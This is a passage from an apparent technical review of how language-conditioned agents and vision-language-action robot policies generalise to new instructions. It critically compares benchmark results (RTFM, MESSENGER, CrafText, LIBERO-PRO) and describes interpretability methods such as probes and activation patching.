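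| Text encoder | Training sentences | Synonym for the object | Synonyms for object and place | Typed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 48% | 3% | 36% |
| Word fragments, no pretraining, typing errors in training | 97% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, averaged over the words | 99% | 94% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with a trained attention layer | 99% | 93% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typing errors in training | 98% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

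The attention layer let the agent relate individual words to parts of the image. The researchers added typing errors by giving each letter a 1% chance of being replaced with the character on a neighbouring key.

BERT helped a lot when only the object noun changed, but it was not enough for typed requests, where the averaged BERT encoder did worse than an encoder that had no pretraining but was trained with typing errors. Handling human sentences evidently required robustness to misspellings as well as knowledge of synonyms, and the best agent had both. Pretraining gave a similar benefit on a simpler task, finding one of two objects. The averaged BERT encoder reached 76% on human descriptions, compared with 61% for a whole-word encoder without pretraining and 50% for chance.

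Five people who had not written the requests also tried to follow them, and succeeded 69% of the time in the putting task and 75% in the finding task. Some requests were ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" in a room where any object could be a toy. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agents scored nearly as high as possible. That may be right, but each person played only twenty episodes, and similar averages for the agent and the people don't show that they failed on the same requests.

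The test also covered only a narrow part of following human instructions. The agent had practised all twenty combinations of object and place, so it only had to recognise which one a person meant. Every request was to put something somewhere, so the agent could ignore the verb. It showed that it could link new phrases to familiar goals. Hill and colleagues list verbs, questions and dialogue as future work.

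### Paraphrases and new goals in a changing world

CrafText, the Minecraft-like world that SuperIgor's designers used for testing, evaluates agents on new wording and new goals separately. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,924 instructions for gathering and crafting, building shapes, placing objects relative to landmarks, and following conditions such as "craft a sword after gathering two stones". Creatures move around on their own, so the world changes even when the agent does nothing. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and hand-written programs check whether the agent has met each goal.

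One test set rewords goals from training. Another, misleadingly called "New Objects", contains new goals in which every object has appeared in training and only the combination is new. For example, an agent that has placed a stone beside a lake and built a square from plants might have to build a square from stone.

| Agent | Training instructions | Paraphrases | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a pretrained text encoder | 40% | 36% | 22% |
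| The same, with a plan written by GPT-4 | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| PPO with FiLM layers | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Dynalang, which predicts future text and images | 15% | 5% | 10% |

For the three PPO agents, paraphrasing lowered success by 4 to 10 points and new goals lowered it by 17 or 18. A pretrained encoder can match sentences that mean the same thing, but it can't supply behaviour the policy has not learned. The GPT-4 plans helped most with new goals, probably because they break an unfamiliar goal into familiar steps. However, the agent with plans lost the most on paraphrases. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that rewording an instruction can lead GPT-4 to write a different plan from the one the agent practised.

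The totals combine tasks of very different difficulty. On gathering and crafting, the agent with plans fell from 70% in training to 43% on new goals. On conditional instructions, it rose from 17% to 20%, and the FiLM agent rose from 7% to 17%. New conditional goals can hardly be easier to understand than practised ones, so the test goals were probably easier to carry out. The size of the overall gap therefore depends partly on which goals the researchers held out.

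The paraphrase test may also be too easy, since GPT-4 wrote both the training sentences and the paraphrases. Volovikova and colleagues say the benchmark's main limitation is its lack of human-written instructions. Hill and colleagues' results with typed requests suggest that scores would be even lower with instructions from real users.

### Reading the rules: RTFM

In all these tests, the sentence describes what the agent should achieve. An agent may also need to learn from text how the world works. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, built a game for this purpose, whose name stands for "Read to Fight Monsters". The agent moves on a grid with two monsters and two items. It receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document of facts in random order. To win one example game, it must:

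1. find the sentence that places goblins in the Order of the Forest;
2. notice that the goblin on the grid is a fire goblin;
3. find the sentence stating that "fanatical" and "shimmering" weapons beat fire monsters;
4. pick up the fanatical sword and fight the goblin.

Carrying the wrong item or fighting the other monster loses the game. The teams and weaknesses change in every episode, so an agent can't memorise that goblins are enemies or that a certain sword is useful. The test games use assignments of monsters, teams, elements and weapon types that never occur in training.

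FiLM lets the text adjust how the network processes the scene. Zhong and colleagues' model, txt2π, also lets the scene adjust how the network processes the text, and uses attention to pick out the parts of the document that are relevant to the goal. The table shows how often the models won a simplified version with stationary monsters and one monster per team.

| Model | Training rules | New rules | New rules, larger grid |
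|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with text | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| FiLM | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| txt2π | 84% | 83% | 66% |

FiLM's success did not fall when the rules changed. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker models often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster, which wins half the time. This habit works equally well under old and new rules because it does not depend on the facts about weapons. A small gap between training and test scores is therefore evidence of reading only if the agent also scores well above what such a habit would achieve.

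The full game has moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied sentences. An agent trained on it from the start won about 23% of training games. Training that added one difficulty at a time raised this to 65% on a small grid and 61% on a larger one. With new rules, the win rates fell to 55% and 43%, while people could win consistently. So txt2π applied new rules almost as well as familiar ones in the simple game, but much less reliably in the full one.

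Zhong and colleagues tested unfamiliar names in a smaller game based on rock-paper-scissors, in which letters beat one another in a cycle described in a document. Models that had trained on some letters learned games with new letters faster than models starting from scratch. But they also trained on the new letters, so the result doesn't show that they could use a new word without further training.

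### Selecting one sentence at a time

A document may contain a dozen facts when the agent needs only one or two at any moment. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces HRLLI, a system with two policies, a selector and an executor. The selector scores each sentence by how well it fits the current state, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one sentence. The executor then chooses the next ten actions, guided by that sentence, before the selector picks again.

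The selector learns from the expected reward from those ten steps, plus a small bonus when the sentence's vector points in a similar direction to the average vector of the states that follow. A separate network learns to predict rewards, which gives both policies more frequent feedback than the game does.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRLLI on RTFM, with the document's sentences in a fixed or a shuffled order. Reader, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, learns a model of the game and searches through moves before acting. The table shows win rates for the shuffled versions, and Reader's figure in each case is from the better of its two variants.

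| Agent | One monster, simple language | One monster, varied language | Two monsters, simple language | Two monsters, varied language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π, long training | 68% | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Reader | 90% | 63% | 47% | 24% |
| HRLLI | 92% | 79% | 55% | 29% |
| Planner with the true simulator | 97% | 97% | 83% | 83% |

HRLLI has the best average among the learning agents in every column, but its lead over Reader in the first column is negligible because HRLLI's own runs differed by about 19 points. In the hardest setting, choosing one of two items and one of two monsters at random would win about 25% of games. The older systems win about that often, and HRLLI wins only slightly more, at 29%.

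The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from selecting sentences. Reselecting at every step made HRLLI perform worse, which supports keeping the same guidance for several steps. But removing the reward predictor also caused a large drop in performance, and the researchers did not test the same system with the whole document instead of a selected sentence. They describe RTFM's changing rules but do not mention holding any back for evaluation, so their results are weaker evidence about new rules than the results from Zhong and colleagues' split.

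### MESSENGER and the names of things

In RTFM, a cell containing a goblin holds the word "goblin", which also appears in the document, so an agent can match identical words without learning what a goblin looks like. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removes this overlap in a game called MESSENGER. The agent must collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. It receives 0.5 for collecting the message, 1 for delivering it and −1 for touching the enemy or reaching the recipient without the message.

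The characters appear as arbitrary symbols, and only the manual describes their roles. People wrote 5,316 descriptions for the manuals, in which the same character may be called a "mage" or a "wizard" and the message may be called "top-secret paperwork". The agent has to learn from reward which symbol goes with which words. For some characters, it can't work this out from which words and symbols appear together. If the mage, the sword and the orb are always in the same games, each of the three words appears equally often with each of the three symbols.

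In the hardest stage, two characters can look the same but have different roles, and the manual distinguishes them only by how they move. A fleeing mage may be the goal while a stationary mage is an enemy, so the agent must watch for several steps before it can tell which sentence applies to which mage.

The test games use new descriptions and give the message or the goal to characters that never had that role in training. Hanjie and colleagues' model, EMMA, uses each character's symbol to search the manual for relevant words, then replaces the symbol with what it found. In the easier stages, EMMA's win rate on the test games was over 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier models, but no model won more than 10% of the test games in the hardest.

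Agents can fail to follow new instructions because they tie characters to roles. If the dog was often the goal in training, a network may learn to walk towards dogs as well as to use the text about them. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called CRL that is meant to prevent this. CRL replaces each character with a learned "concept", such as enemy, and penalises the mutual information between the two, which measures how much the concept reveals about the character. The policy receives only the concepts, so it has less opportunity to learn that dogs are goals.

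### Learning a model of the game from its manual

Nguyen and Lee (2025) introduced LED-WM in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*. The system learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. The policy then trains on episodes that the world model simulates.

The manual enters through attention, as in EMMA. For each character, the network forms a query q from its symbol and its recent movement. It compares the query with a key kⱼ for each sentence j and computes weights

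wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the sentences m. The weighted average of the sentence vectors then takes the character's place on the grid, so a cell that contained an unexplained symbol now contains what the manual says about it.

The system measures movement as the dot product of two unit vectors, one pointing from the agent to the character and the other in the direction of the character's last step. For a ferry directly east of the agent, the result is −1 if it moves west (approaching) and +1 if it moves east (fleeing).

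The table shows win rates on test games. S1 is the easiest stage and S3 the hardest. In S2, every training game has one chasing, one fleeing and one stationary character, but the test games use other mixtures, such as three chasers. S2-dev is similar, but its test games keep the same movements as its training games.

| Method | S1 | S2-dev | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85% | not reported | 45% | 10% |
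| CRL | 88% | not reported | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 97% | 52% | 35% |

Nguyen and Lee also list higher results for EMMA, including 95% on S2 and 22% on S3, which they attribute to gradual training. The S3 figure conflicts with Hanjie and colleagues' statement that no model exceeded 10% on those test games, so the table gives the lower results. Dynalang, another system that learns a world model from text, won almost no test games in the stages where Nguyen and Lee tried it.

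LED-WM's 45-point drop from S2-dev to S2 is the most informative result. Both tests use new sentences and new assignments of roles, and LED-WM handles these almost perfectly when the mixture of movements is the same as in training. The drop may occur because the training games allow a shortcut. They have exactly one chaser, one fleer and one stationary character, so an agent can match every sentence to a character by movement alone and never learn the names. When all three characters are chasers, the agent needs the names to tell them apart. Nguyen and Lee similarly suggest that CRL does better on S2 because, unlike LED-WM, it counters misleading patterns in the training data.

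Results from MESSENGER-WM, a variant whose training games contain more varied movements, are consistent with the view that variety in training matters. When both the combinations of characters and their attributes were new, LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of a possible 1.5. It must have won at least about two-thirds of those games, because a game without a delivery earns at most 0.5. The best version of an earlier world-model method averaged 0.62, even though it also learned from expert demonstrations.

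Nguyen and Lee then let the policy practise on simulated versions of the test games before playing them. This raised the average score on S2-dev only from 1.448 to 1.451. On S3 it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, a change smaller than the variation between runs. The world model may capture something about unfamiliar games, but the practice helped little.

### What a held-out split leaves unchanged

An agent's ability to obey sentences it has never encountered shows that it understands the language only if no narrower skill would produce the same result. Each test keeps part of the training situation fixed, so a narrower skill could still explain the agent's success.

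| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and putting | Which noun goes with the verb | Every word, object and type of movement |
| Typed requests | The wording | The twenty goals |
| CrafText's new goals | The combination of objects, shapes and places | The objects, the rules of the game and the source of the sentences |
| RTFM | Teams and weaknesses | The names and the sequence of steps that wins |
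| MESSENGER | Roles and descriptions | The three roles and the rule that the message comes before the goal |

Chaplot and colleagues' test of gated attention likewise used new pairs of familiar words in familiar sentence patterns. It is also hard to know what is new to a pretrained model such as the one inside SIMA 2, because its earlier training may have covered the test game.

A skilled MESSENGER agent could work by sorting each description into "message", "goal" or "enemy" and then running one fixed routine. The agent would still be using language, because the same grid requires different moves under different manuals and nothing on the grid reveals the roles. A memorised table of whole sentences would not be enough. But success at this task is no reason to expect that the agent could use a sentence such as "the enemy falls asleep after ten steps", which fits none of the three categories.

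A test of generalisation cannot reasonably change everything at once, because no learner could succeed if training and test had nothing in common. People also rely on familiar words and rules when they read a new manual. A claim about generalisation is more useful when it covers both what is new in the test and what is familiar. For example, LED-WM can handle new descriptions and roles when the mixture of movements is familiar, and Hill and colleagues' agent can handle new phrasing when the goals are familiar. Such a claim also needs the score of an agent that ignores the text, since an agent that succeeds without reading will often pass a held-out test too.

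The most revealing tests change something that was always the same in training. For example, a MESSENGER manual could state that the agent must visit the goal before collecting the message. An agent that works out what to do from the text would go to the goal first, while one that uses the text only to identify each character's role would still collect the message first and lose.

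## Whether the policy uses the instruction at all

Some agents fail on new instructions because they ignored the instructions they were trained on. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that ordinary training pushes vision-language-action models (VLAs) towards ignoring instructions, because most robot recordings do little to train a policy to use them.

### Why a policy might ignore language

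A policy trained on recordings may learn to ignore the instruction. In most recordings, the scene almost determines the instruction, so the instruction adds almost no information about the action. A policy that receives only images can therefore fit the recordings nearly as well as one that also receives the instruction. Training tends to find the simpler policy, which here is the image-only one.

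The entropy H(l | v) measures how uncertain the instruction l remains, on average, to someone who has seen the image v. It is 0 if every image goes with one instruction, and 1 bit if every image leaves two equally likely instructions. The conditional mutual information I(a; l | v) measures how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action a for someone who already has the image. The two are related by

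I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v)

The instruction can't add more information about the action than it contains beyond the image, which is H(l | v). The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. If H(l | v) is at most a small number ε, the best image-only policy has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy with both inputs.

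The inequality always holds, but the premise about scenes depends on the data. Xu and colleagues support it by noting that a recording pairs many images with a single sentence. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, cite an audit by Wanna and colleagues in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot datasets were linguistically unique. But even a small set of instructions can be hard to predict from the image. The ball room has only two, and its image gives no hint of which one applies, so H(l | v) is one bit at the start. The premise therefore depends on whether people recorded different tasks in the same scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that an operator typically repeats one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet".

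Even a tiny ε can accompany a large drop in success, because the entropy is an average over frames. Suppose a recording has 200 frames, and only the first 10 leave open which of two objects the arm will pick up. After that, the arm's position shows which one it is. H(l | v) is then 10/200 = 0.05 bits, yet an image-only policy picks the wrong object half the time.

Training tends to find the simpler policy, but this isn't guaranteed. A pretrained vision-language model already links words to objects, so using the word "red" may be easier for it than memorising scenes. If ε is exactly 0, a policy that uses the instruction can have the same loss as one that ignores it, so the recordings don't determine which one training produces. Lian and colleagues overstate the case when they write that such data prevent a model from learning any link between instruction and action beyond what the image supplies,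 because a model could still learn that link even though the data don't require it.

### The same argument with reward

Replacing the imitation loss with a reward leaves the problem in place. Suppose one scene in ten allows two equally likely, incompatible instructions, such as "go to the red ball" and "go to the blue box", and every other scene allows only one. A policy that ignores language can learn the right behaviour for the unambiguous scenes and always pick the same object in the ambiguous ones. It succeeds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of episodes. In general, if a share q of scenes allows k equally likely instructions, such a policy can succeed in

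1 − q(1 − 1/k)

of episodes. In the example, reading the instruction is worth at most five percentage points, and only one episode in ten gives the agent any evidence that the words matter.

Reward has one advantage over imitation. In the 200-frame recording, the imitation loss gives the ten undecided frames only 5% of the weight, whereas a reward at the end depends on the choice the agent makes in them. Reward should therefore give the agent a stronger incentive to read the instruction when scenes are ambiguous. When each scene is paired with only one instruction, neither method gives the agent any incentive to read it. Hermann and colleagues' agents learned words with the help of reward, but in rooms that offered no other clue to the right object.

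### Training without the words

Lian and colleagues trained and tested a VLA without instructions to see how well it could perform from images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. With 50 trials per task, chance could account for much of that gap.

They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark for simulated robot arms that provides 50 human demonstrations of each task. Researchers usually report results on four of its suites, each with ten tasks.

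| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has only one task. The ten Goal tasks all share one scene, so a policy without the instruction should succeed about one time in ten, and it did. The ordinary model's 97.4% shows that it uses its instruction when the data require it. Success in this suite also depends on the text encoder. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a policy with a frozen text encoder often carried out the wrong Goal task, and that fine-tuning the encoder worked much better.

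Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real robot recordings. The image-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with language, but almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. They regard this as the key evidence that VLAs rely on visual shortcuts. Yet the ordinary model, trained on the same recordings, averaged 55.2% in SimplerEnv, so it had apparently learned to use the instruction. These experiments show that a policy can often do without the instruction, but not that a policy will ignore the instruction when it receives one.

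### LIBERO-PRO

To test whether a trained policy ignores its instructions, researchers must change something it could have memorised. LIBERO's standard tests repeat the training tasks with objects shifted so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds five larger changes, which researchers can apply one at a time.

| Change | Example | Could a memorised movement still succeed? |
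|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | A bottle in a different colour | Yes |
| Position | Two objects swap places | No |
| Wording | A paraphrase | Yes |
| Task | The instruction names a different object | No |
| Environment | A different background | Often |

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three widely used VLAs that succeed more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO. When positions or tasks changed, success fell to or near zero in most suites. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38% of the time on Goal tasks with changed positions. In individual trials, a policy reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and made nearly the same movement when its instruction was "xxx".

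Some of these failures have causes other than language. When only the positions change, the instruction stays the same, so a policy that understands it perfectly can still fail by reaching for the old position. A nonsense instruction doesn't request a different task either, and the scene still suggests the familiar one. But *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences lowered success in all four policies it tested on LIBERO. Replacing a noun usually had a smaller effect.

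Changing the task tests instruction use directly, but the result depends on how researchers run the test. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that π0.5 averages 0.01 on changed tasks on the benchmark's leaderboard, but 0.26 in an independent re-evaluation that took the instructions from a different source. The reported collapse to zero therefore depends partly on which instruction the policy received. Overall scores, by contrast, can overstate instruction use. OpenVLA solves no test with changed positions or tasks, yet it scores 0.52 overall because replayed movements still earn credit when only appearance or wording changes.

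### New instructions in a familiar scene

Hou and Zhao left LIBERO's scenes unchanged and wrote 59 new instructions for them, checking that each was physically possible. They ran π0.5 for 20 episodes per task. It succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. The success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object and 11.0% when it used location to specify the other of two similar bowls. When the instruction named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, the policy failed in all 260 episodes.

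Success rates alone don't show whether a policy failed to interpret the instruction or to perform the movement. The policy may have recognised the word "stove" without having learned the movement from that starting point. The Goal suite is informative because training had already paired its scene with ten instructions. π0.5 succeeded on 97% of the familiar Goal tasks and 30% of the new ones. It could evidently tell the ten known instructions apart, but it might have done so by treating each whole sentence as a label for one movement.

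*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to separating how well a policy reads instructions from how well it moves. In its coffee-making test, the instruction identifies one of two objects by position or colour, and the policy has to grasp that object. Training had covered every object and location, but the test combined them with instructions in new ways. The score is how often the arm grasped the correct object, so guessing would give 50%.

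| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 followed spatial instructions perfectly but almost always chose the wrong object when the instruction named a colour. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the policy still moved down when the red object was at the top. It was using the word without grounding it in the image, since a policy that ignored the word would not reliably choose the wrong object. This is the reverse of the shortcut Xu and colleagues describe, because here the word predicted the movement well enough in training that checking the colours added little. Being-H0.5 tended to choose the upper object whatever the instruction was.

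Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested what happens when image and instruction conflict. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as carrying an object to the left, and then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. Across 100 cases, the arm moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time with the original image. This fell to 63% with no image, 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene, and 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement.

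The policy was never trained with a missing image, so the 63% may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The test with a conflicting image is more informative because the image looks normal. In that test, the policy followed the image nearly twice as often as the instruction. However, images and instructions always agreed during training, so the policy had no chance to learn which to follow when they conflict.

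### Whether reward repairs the fault

Most of these policies learned by imitation, not from reward. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training by fine-tuning OpenVLA in simulation to pick up objects and place them in containers.

The supervised version learned from 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which more data stopped helping. The reinforcement learning version started from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, receiving a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it successfully. Both versions performed about equally well under training conditions, but the reinforcement learning version did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables.

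The researchers also tested new containers, new phrasings and scenes with two objects to choose from. They report that reward training helped noticeably with changes of meaning and even more with changes to the physical task, such as moving the object halfway through an episode. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced the comparison. Its supervised policy was stronger than the original supervised policy but still did worse than the reward-trained one.

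That is good evidence that reward improves generalisation, but weak evidence that it makes a policy use the instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. In one example with an unfamiliar object, both policies found the right object, but the supervised policy kept trying to grasp it when already holding it, while the reward-trained policy lifted it and finished the task. Choosing between two objects was also new at test time, so training seems to have done little to make the policy use the object's name.

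*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on LIBERO-PRO's changed positions and tasks, using a planner with 9 billion parameters. Supervised training on a larger model's attempts raised the planner's success from 18.1% to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%. A standalone VLA reached 50.0%. Over 800 paired episodes, the final planner solved 121 that the supervised planner failed, but failed 74 that the supervised planner solved. The gain from reinforcement learning was therefore real but much smaller than the gain from supervised training. The overall figures combine moved objects with changed instructions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better use of language.

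None of these results shows that reward alone fixes the fault, and the 95% example explains why it may not. To settle the question, researchers could train one copy of a VLA by imitation and another by reward in scenes with several incompatible instructions, then record which object each copy reaches for when the instruction changes.

### Adding instructions and layouts

If policies ignore instructions because each training scene allows only one, recording several tasks in each scene should help. Hou and Zhao tried this by fine-tuning π0.5 on some of their new tasks. Training on one task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy with only one task to perform doesn't need to use the instruction. In a harder test, they trained on five new tasks and one original task, and success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they trained on the same five with 40 original tasks, success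 on the new tasks reached only 4%.

The experiment is too small to establish Hou and Zhao's view that this is a fundamental limit on how many instructions current VLAs can learn. The 28% and 4% represent 14 and 2 successes out of 50. Both runs also had the same number of training steps, so adding 40 tasks left fewer steps for the five. The near-perfect results on LIBERO's original Goal tasks show that a VLA can learn ten instructions for one scene. But learning to distinguish familiar instructions is easier than learning to interpret new ones. After training on all 40 original tasks and 16 new ones, π0.5 succeeded on 20.4% of the full set of new instructions, about the same as before.

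Singh and Kanjilal generated about 133,000 training trajectories by moving and rotating objects, transferring tasks to other rooms and tables, and paraphrasing every instruction. Their policy also receives a list of visible objects and their positions from a separate perception system. The policy scored 0.72 overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier VLA on the leaderboard. On changed tasks, it averaged 0.52, twice the 0.26 that π0.5 achieved with the same source of instructions. It learned entirely by imitation, so a large improvement doesn't require reward. These scores don't separate the effect of the varied data from that of the explicit object positions.

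### Changing the order of training

Another approach is to teach movement before language. Many VLAs have an action expert, a network that turns the vision-language model's internal features into continuous movements and normally starts from random weights. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trains this network on images and actions without the instructions, then adds the instructions and trains the whole system.

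Xu and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a reason to learn the image-only policy first. If a policy has already learned what it can from the images and those weights stay fixed, it can reduce the remaining error only by using the instruction. APT doesn't keep the weights fixed in its second stage, so this argument applies to it only loosely.

The best evidence comes from a simulated pick-and-place test in which the researchers trained the same design with and without the first stage. Pretraining raised success from 56% to 84% on unseen objects and from 66% to 92% with unseen containers. On LIBERO-PRO's changed positions and tasks, APT averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. That comparison is less secure because it relies on a score of about 1% for π0.5 on changed tasks. This score is in line with the leaderboard, but π0.5 reached 26% in a re-evaluation cited by Singh and Kanjilal, only slightly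 below APT's 28% on those tasks.

Lin and colleagues instead pretrain the policy without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, describe each in words, and train on the words, the robot's state and the actions. Mixing this with ordinary pretraining raised success by 45 percentage points on real-robot tasks and by up to 17.8 points in simulation, compared with no pretraining. These gains are in ordinary task success, so they may come from better movement as well as better use of instructions.

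Lian and colleagues' LangForce adds a term to the training objective that favours internal action features from which the model can predict the instruction better than from the image alone. Average success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real robot working with a block of an unfamiliar colour succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, up from 2. In APT's comparison on LIBERO-PRO, LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the task changed but worse when the objects' positions changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that pushing a policy towards language can make it neglect visual information it needs.

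### Re-binding the meaning of a sentence

Some policies fail on a paraphrased instruction even though probes of their internal features show that they have identified the right task. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) attribute this to the way VLAs encode the instruction together with a constantly changing image. They instead encode the instruction separately with T5, a pretrained text model whose weights stay fixed, then combine the result with the visual features and retrain the action expert from scratch.

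The researchers trained only on the original wording of LIBERO's ten Goal tasks and tested 4,092 episodes with paraphrases.

| Policy | Before re-binding | After re-binding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.47% | 49.12% |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.82% | 70.94% |
| π0.5 | 73.60% | 75.59% |

Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while keeping its original language input gave only 47.31%, so most of the gain came from changing how the sentence reaches the action expert. The benefit was small for π0.5, which already handled paraphrases well. π0.5 also depended heavily on its instruction in these scenes. When Yin and Zhang fed the instruction for a different task into its main language input, success at the original task fell to 2.88%.

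All the paraphrases described the ten training tasks, so re-binding may repair sensitivity to wording without helping a robot carry out tasks it was not trained on.

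## What can be found inside the network

When a policy ignores its instruction, information from the instruction may be lost before it reaches the action outputs, or it may reach them but have too little influence. Both faults can produce the same behaviour, so researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its units output as it runs, to tell them apart.

Studies of the network's internals can support three different claims. Information is decodable if someone can compute it from the activations. The information affects the action if changing it inside the network changes what the agent does. A person understands the behaviour if they can predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

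Being able to decode an instruction from part of the network is weak evidence that this part affects the agent, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs. Suppose one unit in the ball-room network outputs 1 for "go to the red ball" and −1 for "go to the blue box", and the next layer multiplies that output by zero. Anyone can read the instruction from this unit with perfect accuracy, but the unit has no effect on the agent.

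People can understand an agent without looking inside its network. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi study, people who had read the agent's instruction lost far fewer games, even though nobody had analysed the network.

### Four methods

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small model to predict a property from recorded activations | The property is decodable |
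| Attention map | Plots how much each part of the network draws on each word or image patch | A hint about where information comes from |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Those activations affect the output |
| Steering | Adds to chosen activations or overwrites them | Those activations can affect the output |

A linear probe computes w · x + b from a list of activations x. The researcher keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A larger probe may memorise its training examples, so researchers can also train it on shuffled labels to see how much it gains from memorising.

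Later layers may discard the information that attention brings in, so a high attention weight is not evidence of an effect on the action.

Activation patching directly tests whether activations inside the network affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the red ball is on the left, and the agent steps left with probability 0.9 when told to go to the ball and 0.1 when told to go to the box. The researcher runs the agent with the box instruction but replaces layer 3's activations with those from the ball run. If the probability of stepping left rises to 0.7, the patch has restored (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75% of the difference, so layer 3 carries information that affects the choice.

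Steering doesn't need a second run. If the agent slows down when a researcher raises a group of activations, that group can affect speed, although the network may not normally use it that way. None of the four methods establishes understanding by itself. Researchers would also have to use the finding to predict behaviour in new situations and check the predictions.

### Word learning in a small agent

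*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) studied an agent that learned 56 one-word instructions from reward. The words named 40 shapes, ten colours, two patterns, two relative shades and two directions. In each episode, the agent received one word and had to bump into whichever of two objects matched it. The network concatenated the word's embedding with the image features and passed the result to a recurrent memory.

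The agent learned its first words slowly and later ones much faster. Learning to see and move accounted for only part of the early delay. Even among agents that already had those skills, one that started with 20 words learned new words faster than one that started with two.

The researchers also tested how agents interpreted an ambiguous word. During training, "dax" always went with a black pencil, so it could have meant either the colour or the shape. Each agent then had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and so did one that had learned eight of each. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because the pixel values provide it directly. These results come close to the third claim, since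 they let someone predict an agent's choice from its training vocabulary, though only for three vocabularies.

The researchers plotted the word embeddings with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together in a two-dimensional plot. Shape words and colour words formed separate groups, although the embeddings started out random and training included no labels for these categories.

They then modified the network so that the instruction determined an attention weight for every location in each of three image layers. Colour and shade words drew mostly on the lower layers, while shape words drew more on the higher ones. With direction words, less of the total activation came from the visual side of the network. The researchers conclude that direction words depend more on action than on vision.

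The measurements do not establish that conclusion. Small activations can have a large effect if the next layer's weights on them are large, and the study did not patch or remove any activations. The objects also always stood in the same two places at the front of the room, so "left" may have required little visual processing in this world.

### Training an agent to report its target

A probe can also be part of training. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020) used one while training a BabyAI agent with PPO. The agent's instructions had several parts, such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box", so the correct target changed during the episode. At every step, a linear probe predicted the current target from the agent's recurrent memory, and its errors were used to update the agent's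 weights as well as the probe's.

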